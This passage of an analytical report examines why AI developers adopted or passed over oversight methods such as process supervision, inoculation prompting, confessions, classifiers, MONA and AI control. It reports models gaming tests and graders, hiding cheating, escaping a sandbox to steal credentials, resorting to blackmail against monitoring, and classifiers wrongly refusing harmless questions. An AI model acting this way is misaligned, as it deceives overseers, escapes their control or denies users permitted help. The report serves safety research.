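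If better pretraining is the main cause, a company could follow the rule perfectly and still lose most of what the rule protects. Redwood Research had already warned against focusing too much on accidental grading, partly because OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of old ones, which can pass on uninformative reasoning. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI went further and called the chain of thought too fragile to be a long-term basis for safety. His colleague Yo Shavit replied that even if it will eventually break, that is no reason to break it early when nothing is ready to replace it.

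Developers may be able to recover some monitorability by using more computing power. In its December 2025 study, OpenAI asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had used a hint, and let the monitor read the models' reasoning about those questions. Monitoring improved, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly at first. A developer would need the extra computing power only for cases that called for a closer look. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the follow-up answers, so the method still depends on reasoning that has not been trained to look good.

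Pachocki also hopes to combine the chain of thought with monitors that read a network's internal activity. In December, the UK institute judged that other methods could not yet fully replace visible reasoning. OpenAI says it will not accept a further loss of monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it has not specified the limit.

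## What became of oversight methods that cost little or no accuracy

If developers passed over the four methods mainly because they reduce accuracy, methods that reduce it little or not at all should have been adopted more. Process supervision does not fit this explanation well. OpenAI researchers found that it raised accuracy and thought this might help it spread, but OpenAI later decided not to score its models' reasoning.

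### Process supervision

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of training a reward model, the model that scores solutions. In one of the paper's problems, a fraction equals 2/5 and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, x. The correct working gives 5x = 6x − 14, so x is 14. Suppose a solution forgets to double the 7, writes 5x = 6x − 7, and answers 7. With outcome supervision, the reward model learns only that the solution is wrong, while process supervision also identifies the wrong line.

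People had to label the steps, and the team collected about 800,000 labels, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They mostly showed the labellers wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highly, because each one exposed a mistake by the model. In a smaller experiment, they estimated that choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling randomly chosen solutions.

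The trained reward model estimates the probability $p_i$ that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product:

$$\text{score}=\prod_i p_i$$

A ten-step solution with a probability of 0.98 at every step scores 0.82. If one step drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25.

To test the reward models, the team had a fixed model write many solutions to each problem and let the reward model choose one. The process-supervised version chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 competition mathematics problems. On 234 questions from recent mathematics and science exams, it chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-supervised version and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

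The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so the team ran a more controlled comparison on smaller models, using the large process-supervised model instead of people to label solutions. Process supervision again did better, regardless of the amount of training data. An earlier study by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues had found process and outcome supervision about equally accurate on grade-school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues think that study used too few step labels to show a difference.

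They called their result a negative alignment tax. They argued that any tax can hinder adoption because developers are under pressure to deploy the most capable model, so a negative tax could encourage it. They did not know whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

Sixteen months later, OpenAI released o1-preview under its rule against grading the chain of thought, which excludes process supervision of the reasoning. Bowen Baker worked on both the 2023 paper and the 2025 study that explained the risk of such grading. Process supervision of chains of thought at OpenAI therefore counts as "paper only".

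A measured gain in accuracy was evidently not enough for adoption. The gain came from ranking finished solutions, and Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote them. That model therefore could not learn to write flawed solutions that the scorer rated highly. Reinforcement learning would give it thousands of steps in which to learn this, which is one reason DeepSeek rejected process reward models for training while still finding them useful for ranking. The accuracy gain may not have carried over to the kind of training that developers went on to use.

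Process supervision did not reduce accuracy, but it added substantial development work because a large team of screened workers had to label the reasoning steps.

### Inoculation prompting

Lightman and colleagues warned that, in the worst case, models trained on outcomes could become misaligned after learning to exploit their rewards. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic researchers Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) later produced such a model on purpose by training one the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew it could hack. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other companies' infrastructure to get an answer key. The version they started from never made such an attack. The trained model still appeared well behaved in tests with no obvious grader.

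Inoculation prompting is a simple way to limit this kind of damage. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as hard-coding answers to pass the tests, and removes it after training. Rewarding a model for hard-coding in response to ordinary requests changes how it handles ordinary requests. If the prompt asks for hard-coding, the model can earn the same reward by following instructions, so training is less likely to change its behaviour elsewhere.

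*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method in four settings where a model learned from flawed examples. In one, every example was a mathematics solution whose correct answer matched the user's guess. The team wanted the model to learn the mathematics without learning to agree with wrong guesses. Across the four settings, inoculation reduced the unwanted behaviour without substantially reducing the intended skill. The instructions that worked best were generally those that most reliably produced the bad behaviour before training.

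The behaviour can come back if a user asks for it. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard-coded solutions to programming problems. Without inoculation, the model hard-coded 96.3% of its answers to new problems. A version of inoculation that mixed in clean examples reduced this to 4.9%, but the rate returned to 75.6% when a user typed the training instruction or something close to it. When Africa and Holmes replaced the instruction with a special token that users cannot type, the 75.6% rate fell to 29.7%, about the same as the original model's. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two smaller models similarly exploited a loophole almost every time with the training instruction and almost never without it.

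In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used inoculation in reinforcement learning. The co-authors included Leike and Uesato, who had both worked on process supervision. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that models that learned to hack coding tasks in that study also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. When the training prompt presented hacking as acceptable, the models still hacked but did not become broadly misaligned. Inoculation was the most reliable remedy tested.

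Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that it could pass only by cheating. In one prompt, they told the model that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". They then checked whether it would, for example, use blackmail to block a new monitoring system, or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. The inoculated models hacked in nearly every training task but scored about as well on these checks as models that had never learned to hack.

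Teaching the model the same idea in advance did not work. Jose and Stastny first trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed that view, even when challenged, but once it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than the ordinary hacking model.

Other results are less encouraging. Jose and Stastny note that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation on the models they tested. Africa and Holmes cite a study in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. In *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, Jose tried several prompts on a set of realistic reward hacks, and none cleanly reduced the resulting misalignment.

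Anthropic nevertheless soon used inoculation prompting in production. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published about three months after the November study, says that training included the method "in our highest-risk settings". Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview calls the method a "backup mitigation", used alongside checks of the training environments and monitoring of the training data. Both statements tie the method to a particular model, so it belongs under "production use documented". Neither document gives a figure for the accuracy loss or for the share of training that used the method.

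Inoculation prompting and MONA are both responses to reward hacking, but they act at different points:

| | MONA | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer changes | Which rewards reinforce each step | The instructions in the training prompt |
| What the developer has to supply | A forecast of each step's value | A description of the unwanted behaviour |
| Effect on hacking in training | Removes the incentive for multi-step hacks | Leaves the hack and its reward in place |
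| Main risk to performance | The model misses good plans that the overseer doesn't recognise | The model may learn to hack sooner |

Unlike MONA, inoculation requires some advance knowledge of the behaviour, as Wichers and colleagues acknowledge. In some of their tests, it also made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests. Inoculation limits what a model learns from a reward it should not have received, but it doesn't help anyone judge the model's work, so it is only a partial substitute for better oversight.

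Inoculation has not eliminated reward hacking at Anthropic. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic said that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misbehaviour. Qi and colleagues likewise recommend inoculation only alongside testing the environments and monitoring training.

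### Confessions

When Baker and colleagues penalised an agent for writing about its cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that instead rewards honest admissions. A version of GPT-5 Thinking can write a report after its answer that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer.

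Suppose a coding agent earns 1 point for passing its tests and 1 point for an honest confession. If it alters the tests, it earns both points by admitting it but should earn only the first if it denies it. Boaz Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and keep the reward for its bad behaviour.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" after its first sentence, which had 11 words, apparently to convince a grader that it had followed the instruction. In its confession, it stated that the count was wrong.

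Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of cases. That would mean it failed to admit about 9% of its violations if it broke instructions in half of all cases, but 44% if it broke them in a tenth. OpenAI attributes most of these failures to confusion, such as when instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed a mistake, rather than to deliberate concealment.

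OpenAI also trained a model using a weak judge that the model could fool. The model learned to exploit the judge when answering questions, and its true accuracy fell. Its confessions became more accurate over the same period, although the judge that graded them was just as easy to fool. OpenAI thinks this happened because telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent story. This may not hold for a more capable model, or for one with a stronger incentive to lie.

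There is no obvious reason for confession training to reduce accuracy much, because the answer earns the same reward with or without a confession. Training the confession could still affect the answer, though, because the same network writes both. OpenAI compared the model with one trained the same way without confessions, but its announcement gives no figure for any difference in accuracy. A developer would also need computing power to generate confessions and, during training, to run the model that scores them, though it could request confessions only when it wanted them.

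Confessions might be particularly useful for models that write little reasoning, since OpenAI found that they worked even when the model answered without a chain of thought. They reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it. OpenAI called the work a proof of concept and said it had not trained confessions at large scale, so the method was "paper only" in December 2025, when OpenAI said it planned to scale it up.

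### Safeguards outside the model

Developers also use safeguards that have drawbacks but don't change the model's weights. These safeguards don't make the model's reasoning easier to check, but they are evidence of which other drawbacks a company will accept.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate models that screen conversations for prohibited material, such as help with chemical weapons. They take extra computing to run and sometimes block harmless questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they wrongly flagged 1.50% of questions from a general chemistry test and 26.05% of questions from GPQA, a much harder test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, so a developer can reduce wrong refusals by spending more on computing.

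For someone asking hard chemistry questions, a wrong refusal is as unhelpful as a wrong answer. If a model could answer 80% of such questions correctly and the classifiers blocked 26% of them at random, the user would get correct answers to about 59%. That loss is as large as the legibility tax in OpenAI's experiment, but it affects a narrow group of users. The paper found no significant increase in refusals across ordinary traffic.

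Anthropic first deployed models with blocking classifiers in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a gap in classifier coverage that lasted until April 2026. The rule against grading chains of thought also had lapses.

A company can also remove an external safeguard for some customers. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of the same model. Fable 5 has safeguards that block high-risk biology and cybersecurity tasks, and Anthropic lifted those safeguards for Mythos 5. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the next pair also shares one model, and Fable has added classifiers. A developer that uses checkability training can't restore the lost accuracy for some customers unless it keeps two models, because the loss is built into the weights.

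OpenAI took on the expense of extra computing when it began monitoring customers' use of GPT-6 Astra with tools, though it gives no figure. This expense can reduce OpenAI's profit or raise its prices rather than reduce Astra's accuracy. OpenAI says the monitoring system parallels its internal one and expects it to show where training needs improvement.

### Whether accuracy explains the difference

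Three of the five oversight methods that reduce accuracy little or not at all have documented production use: inoculation prompting, blocking classifiers and deployed monitoring. Process supervision of the chain of thought has none, and confessions had none as of December 2025. None of the four methods with larger accuracy losses has documented production use in its original form.

One would expect this pattern if accuracy mattered a great deal to adoption, but nine cases are very few. If adoption had nothing to do with accuracy and three of the nine methods were picked at random, all three would come from the group with little or no accuracy loss about 12% of the time. Without the two safeguards, which do a different job from the rest, only one adopted method remains, and a random pick would come from that group 43% of the time. Both figures also assume that methods whose use is unknown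 were not adopted.

The cases are not a random sample. Inoculation prompting and blocking classifiers are prominent partly because Anthropic said it was using them. Methods that reduce accuracy little or not at all, but that no company adopted, attract less attention. A comparison can easily omit them and so overstate how often such methods are adopted.

The methods also differ in how easily they fit into existing training. Inoculation requires a few extra sentences in a prompt, and a classifier or monitor can run beside a finished model. Process supervision, checkability training and MONA all need a new source of scores that stays reliable while a model trains against it. Ease of fit matches the adoption record about as well as accuracy does, and it helps explain why process supervision did not spread even though it improved accuracy. It explains less about question decomposition, which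 needs no new scorer and which Anthropic adopted in a form that improved performance.

Timing could matter too. Reward hacking was already a problem in Claude's training when Anthropic adopted inoculation, while MONA was designed for systems that people could not yet build.

A method that loses a lot of accuracy but takes almost no work to add would be the most informative case. DeepSeek's language reward comes closest, since it just requires counting words, but it reduced accuracy only slightly.

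## What developers said about why

Companies rarely explain why they don't use a method, though DeepSeek published its reasons for giving up on process reward models. Most public explanations come from individual researchers, in interviews and blog comments. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind has given the most detailed ones, about MONA. He is well placed to know, but he also helped invent the method and works for a company that may or may not use it.

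### Shah on MONA

Readers questioned Shah online in early 2025, soon after the paper came out. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, then interviewed him on 4 December 2025, the recording date that Wiblin gives. Shah's views changed in between:

| Question | Early 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Is there enough reward hacking to justify MONA? | No, so developers probably shouldn't use it yet | Unclear, but use now is plausible if multi-step hacking is a big problem |
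| How would it affect performance? | It imposes an alignment tax of unknown size | At current capability levels, it would probably help |
| What is hard about it? | Working out how to provide good approval | Getting much more human input |

One reader asked why, if MONA worked, companies weren't already using it to train agents that operate computers. Shah declined to speculate, saying this was tricky for a company employee to do in public. But he thought he could probably suggest better ways for any leading developer to reach its own goals. He evidently didn't think non-use proved that a company had examined the method and rejected it.

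His own reason for waiting was that he expected MONA to often lower the reward a developer observes, because ordinary reinforcement learning optimises that reward directly and MONA does not. Since there was little serious reward hacking, and even less that took multiple steps, he thought a developer would gain almost nothing from using it. In a discussion under *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI*, a funder's guide to safety projects from early 2025, he added that ordinary methods such as human ratings already gave good enough alignment.

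Observed reward differs from accuracy. In the test-writing experiment, a developer comparing the two agents only by their training scores would have chosen the wrong one. Shah and his co-authors warned in their post that MONA will often produce an agent that looks worse, and that a developer might need a good separate test to see that it isn't.

Shah thought that on everyday tasks, an agent with a careless overseer would waste some clicks but still be useful. If the agent was booking a restaurant table and the overseer approved a click on the menu, the overseer could see what had happened and should next approve going back, and then the link for bookings. Shah took no position on how such an agent would compare with one trained on outcomes.

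By December Shah was more optimistic. He told 80,000 Hours that MONA matters only once developers use reinforcement learning on long tasks with many steps, which he thought had really begun only that year. He also guessed that an overseer's approval would make training more efficient, but said this was speculation and that the paper had not examined it. Ordinary training may give one reward for a whole attempt, and the algorithm must then infer which actions earned it. An overseer can instead reward actions separately, giving an agent a high reward for its tests and a slightly lower one for code that uses the wrong software library.

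If the December guess is right, a loss of accuracy is not a good reason to keep MONA out of Gemini, and the main obstacle is labour. The published experiments can't confirm the guess because they used tasks chosen to be hackable. Shah also did not say whether Google DeepMind had ever considered and rejected MONA for a Gemini model.

He did say that almost everyone he could think of had responded to MONA by saying it obviously wouldn't perform well and nobody would use it. He didn't say who these people were, or whether any of them decided how to train models. Still, his account suggests that an expected loss of performance put people off before anyone had measured one.

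### OpenAI and Anthropic

No one at OpenAI appears to have explained publicly why checkability training went no further. When OpenAI announced the research in 2024, it described the balance between performance and legibility as worth understanding and addressing, and did not suggest that the loss in performance had ruled the method out. Jakub Pachocki has explained the rule against supervising the chain of thought much more directly, but that is a rule OpenAI adopted.

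In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike, who worked on the checkability paper, discussed scalable oversight, the effort to help people supervise AI on tasks they can't easily check themselves. He described the proposals so far as little more than ideas and said that nobody really knew how well they worked. He was talking about the whole field, so although this uncertainty would be a sensible reason to keep an unproven method out of a commercial model, his remark doesn't show that anyone rejected checkability training because of it.

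Anthropic said it used separate contexts in its multi-agent research tool to get better and faster answers. This does little to explain why it didn't use the 2023 version of decomposition to make reasoning more faithful. The researchers who tested that version may have given their reasons somewhere less prominent.

The closest thing to a specific argument from Anthropic's staff concerns MONA, a competitor's method. Fabien Roger, a safety researcher now at Anthropic, debated it with Shah in the discussion under the funder's guide. Roger said he would advise companies to accept an alignment tax for other safeguards before accepting one for process-based rewards. He would change his advice if MONA's tax were tiny, or if there were decent evidence that MONA solved invisible, long-term reward hacking with catastrophic consequences. He was giving personal advice and did not describe any decision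 by Anthropic.

### Whether developers needed it yet

Shah's claim that there was little serious reward hacking was reasonable in January 2025, because his own team had trouble producing any. According to the team's follow-up post, *MONA three month later*, the model rarely hacked in early versions of the test-writing task, so ordinary training and MONA both produced safe behaviour.

The claim was soon out of date. In February 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code to fit particular tests. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites the evaluator METR's finding that reward hacking became increasingly evident in early and mid-2025. In one test that MIRI reproduces, the rate of hacking was 80%. It stayed at 80% when the prompt asked the model not to cheat, and was 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods the task's designer probably intended.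 MIRI campaigns against developing superintelligence, but the developers themselves have reported similar behaviour. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tendency to hack tests among the worrying signs in early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning.

More reward hacking doesn't necessarily create a need for MONA. A model can use a single step to write code that handles only the tested cases, and MONA doesn't prevent hacks within a step. Developers could also recognise many of the hacks, so they corrected the rewards. Anthropic added inoculation prompting as a backup.

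Roger and Shah disagreed about whether developers would know when they needed to change their training methods. Roger thought that if long-term optimisation caused trouble, the people training the models would obviously switch to shorter-term objectives. Shah thought they might not recognise the cause. In his example, a coding agent learns to leave out error checks because this makes its programs faster. Errors later turn up in use, and the developer attributes them to the difficulty of anticipating everything. The developer would learn what had gone wrong only after training a second agent with MONA and finding that its code had fewer bugs.

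Roger found this plausible, and expected it to become much more likely once failures of this kind appeared in products. A company might patch the failures one by one without noticing their common cause. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of 2025 and 2026 describe finding and fixing particular hacks, but they can't show whether a shared cause went unnoticed. Roger suggested that companies disclose enough about their training for outsiders to look for shared causes. Shah thought this would require a drastic increase in transparency, which would conflict with security and commercial interests.

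General remarks by other staff also fit the idea that costly methods weren't needed yet. An Anthropic researcher's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal document, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a post on the blog of OpenAI's Boaz Barak, describes models as becoming more aligned as they grow more capable, but not fast enough to match the rising stakes. Neither remark explains a decision about a particular method. Shah also told Wiblin that success with current models is weak evidence about future ones, because models too capable for people to oversee don't exist yet.

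"No need yet" explains the absence of MONA in January 2025 much better than it would explain its absence in late 2026. Shah himself was no longer relying on that reason by December 2025. It also explains little about checkability training, since people were already using models to write work they couldn't easily check.

### The cost of human judgement

If a developer trained an agent on 10,000 tasks, with 16 attempts per task and 50 steps per attempt, MONA would need 8 million judgements, ten times as many as the step labels that Lightman's team collected at OpenAI. At $50 an hour, the judgements would cost about $6.7 million if each took a minute, and $400 million if each took an hour, which might be more realistic for a hard forecast.

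On these invented figures, a large company could afford the labour if quick judgements were good enough. Larger steps would reduce the number of judgements needed. Shah suggested that a single step for an agent using a computer could include perhaps 100 clicks or similar actions, though MONA would not prevent a hack that fitted within one step.

A developer could also have a language model do the judging, as the MONA team did. Companies already use models to score a great deal of training, so replacing human judges is not a radical step. The difficulty is then the quality of the model's judgments. DeepSeek found that models came to exploit a learned scorer, and in Heath's small experiment with learned approval, the agent avoided hacking but rarely did the task.

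In early 2025, Shah said that by far the biggest open question about MONA was how to provide approval that makes the model perform well. He didn't think anyone had tried to answer it. He also thought that a developer that first tried MONA when problems arose would get bad results, while one that had already practised providing approval would do much better. A developer that waits until it needs MONA could therefore underestimate how well the method can work.

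Human labour explains less about the other methods. Checkability training uses a trained verifier and known answers, and Kirchner and colleagues needed people mainly to test the results. Decomposition needed worked examples and extra calls to the model, but no large team of labellers.

### Fitting a method into Gemini

Shah's best-known explanation of why safety work moves slowly is that Google DeepMind has to produce a single set of Gemini weights that satisfies perhaps 100 requirements, such as following instructions, working in several languages and running fast. A change meant to improve safety can have unexpected effects on the other requirements, so he said the company can make only a few of the many possible safety improvements at a time.

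He was explaining why outsiders should think of AI companies as apathetic rather than as adversaries, not why Gemini didn't use MONA. Earlier, when asked whether his team could veto a launch, he said its role is advisory. If he has a concern, he takes it to his manager, Anca Dragan, who also co-leads Gemini's post-training. If she agrees, she can recommend against the launch, but Google's chief executive can overrule her.

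Shah said that filters outside the model are easier to update than the weights. This explanation fits much of the adoption record, since the safeguards with documented production use include classifiers and monitors that run alongside a finished model. Inoculation prompting affects the weights, but a developer can add it by editing prompts.

It fits MONA slightly less well. Shah had said earlier that MONA could go into production "basically immediately", because his team had found it about as hard to run as ordinary reinforcement learning. The two statements are compatible if the code is easy to change but the effects on a model like Gemini are hard to predict. He had also acknowledged that the experiments avoided much of the difficulty of defining approval for a real product.

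Integration difficulty can't be a complete explanation either, because developers keep changing how they train their models. Google reported changes to its reinforcement learning algorithm for Gemini 2.5, which presumably also risked side effects. It had a clear reason to accept that risk because the changes allowed longer training. Developers have limited engineering time, and a safety method's expected effect on performance will influence whether they spend any on it.

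Shah's advice to outsiders who want a company to adopt something was to specify exactly what it should do and explain why that won't hurt its other requirements. A method known to reduce accuracy can't meet the second condition, so even a small loss could keep it out of a model without anyone deciding that the loss was unacceptable in itself.

### Staff who moved on

MONA's core team had moved to other projects, for what Shah called "a variety of reasons", by the time readers asked for more realistic experiments. OpenAI's Superalignment team had broken up before the checkability paper appeared. These changes help explain why neither group published an obvious follow-up.

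Staff departures are a weaker explanation of why the companies didn't use the methods. Shah stayed at Google DeepMind and could still argue for MONA there. Anthropic has listed Leike, Roger and Ethan Perez, who co-wrote the decomposition paper, as potential mentors for a research programme that includes scalable oversight. People with the relevant knowledge were still working on related problems, though Leike had moved to a different company.

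Shah also said in the December interview that, over the previous year or two, his team had come to need more people willing to get an obvious improvement into the product and fewer who wanted to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. This shift could favour a simple method over one such as MONA, whose central problem was still unsolved. If someone solved that problem, the shift could also help MONA, because the remaining work would be the kind the team was hiring for.

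### Cheaper substitutes

Roger said he preferred using weaker models, where possible, and AI control to process-based rewards. AI control means safeguards designed to work even if a model is trying to get around them. Shah was also enthusiastic about control. He told Wiblin that in the medium term, Google DeepMind would probably rely on it to argue that Gemini was safe, at least for misalignment and internal use.

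Control means treating an AI agent somewhat like an employee who might be dishonest. In the arrangement Shah described, the agent has its own identity and doesn't inherit all of its user's permissions. It has to request each permission and explain the need for it. A monitor reads the agent's chain of thought and refers the most suspicious cases to people. If the agent gave a false explanation, investigators have a record of it.

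None of this requires the developer to train a less accurate model, though the restrictions and monitoring can slow an agent down and use computing power. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra shows that at least one developer will use this kind of safeguard despite these drawbacks. Roger and Shah work for different companies, and Roger was directly comparing control with process-based rewards. The availability of a substitute therefore has some of the best support among the reasons considered so far.

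But control doesn't replace everything MONA offers, because a monitor has to notice a hack, while MONA is meant to stop a model from learning a multi-step hack even if nobody would notice it. So whether control is good enough depends on how common undetectable hacks are. Roger guessed that the typical models companies would use to speed up safety research wouldn't have this problem. Shah argued that a developer could have the problem without recognising it, but he didn't say any already did.

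Other substitutes address different needs. Barak and his OpenAI colleagues, quoted in Willison, argued that a reward for honest confessions would be harder to hack than the reward for the task. Kim and Lee's translator removed almost all of the accuracy loss from checkability training. It could be a reason not to use the 2024 version, but it appeared more than a year and a half later, so it can't explain why developers didn't act earlier.

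### Competition

Leike thought competition might make even a 10% loss in performance prohibitive. Roger made a similar argument, with low confidence, that doesn't depend on the exact size of the loss. He suggested that companies will find and use an oversight method anyway if it makes models more capable, but otherwise won't use it because the evidence that it reduces risk is too weak. After Shah replied, Roger said he had been at least somewhat wrong.

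The argument is strongest when a method benefits everyone but the loss falls on the company that uses it. Suppose two developers can each adopt a method that makes a shared disaster less likely. Each company gains 3 units for every adoption, whether its own or its rival's. A company that adopts alone loses 10 units because customers leave, and its rival gains 8. If both adopt, customers have no better alternative, and each company loses 2.

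| | Rival doesn't adopt | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **Company doesn't adopt** | 0 | 11 |
| **Company adopts** | −7 | 4 |

The figures show the company's gain or loss. It does better by not adopting, whatever its rival does. The same is true for the rival, so neither adopts and both get 0, when each would have got 4 if both had adopted. This can happen even if both companies care about safety.

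Shah told Wiblin that companies want to release a finished model as soon as they can, and that his team can ask for more time for safety tests, but not unlimited time. Asked about limiting how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, he said a company could set its own limit, but an industry standard would be better because it would be more stable. Sebastian Farquhar, MONA's first author, likewise hoped that a coalition would support AI systems that were good enough rather than as powerful as possible, and he called this a gamble.

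Developers do accept some disadvantages without waiting for their rivals. OpenAI gives up any gains from grading chains of thought, and pays to monitor Astra. Anthropic's classifiers sometimes refuse harmless questions. DeepSeek kept a language reward that slightly lowered its model's performance on programming problems.

These sacrifices differ from the ones in the example because most of them also benefit the company. Most of the safeguards protect it from embarrassment, lawsuits or damage to its own systems, and DeepSeek's reward made its product more pleasant to read. If adopting the method were worth another 8 units to the company, the bottom row of the table would become 1 and 12, and adoption would be the better choice in both columns. Competition doesn't stop a company from making sacrifices for safety when it gets enough of the benefit itself.

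The sacrifices developers accepted were also small or hard for customers to see. None is known to have lowered a model's accuracy on ordinary work by anything like 20 percentage points. The record therefore contradicts the claim that competition rules out every sacrifice, but not Leike's claim that it rules out large ones. Neither Shah nor Leike said that competition had kept a particular method out of a particular model. Roger came closest when he said that competitive pressure might make reducing product failures a stronger reason to try MONA than reducing the risk of catastrophe.
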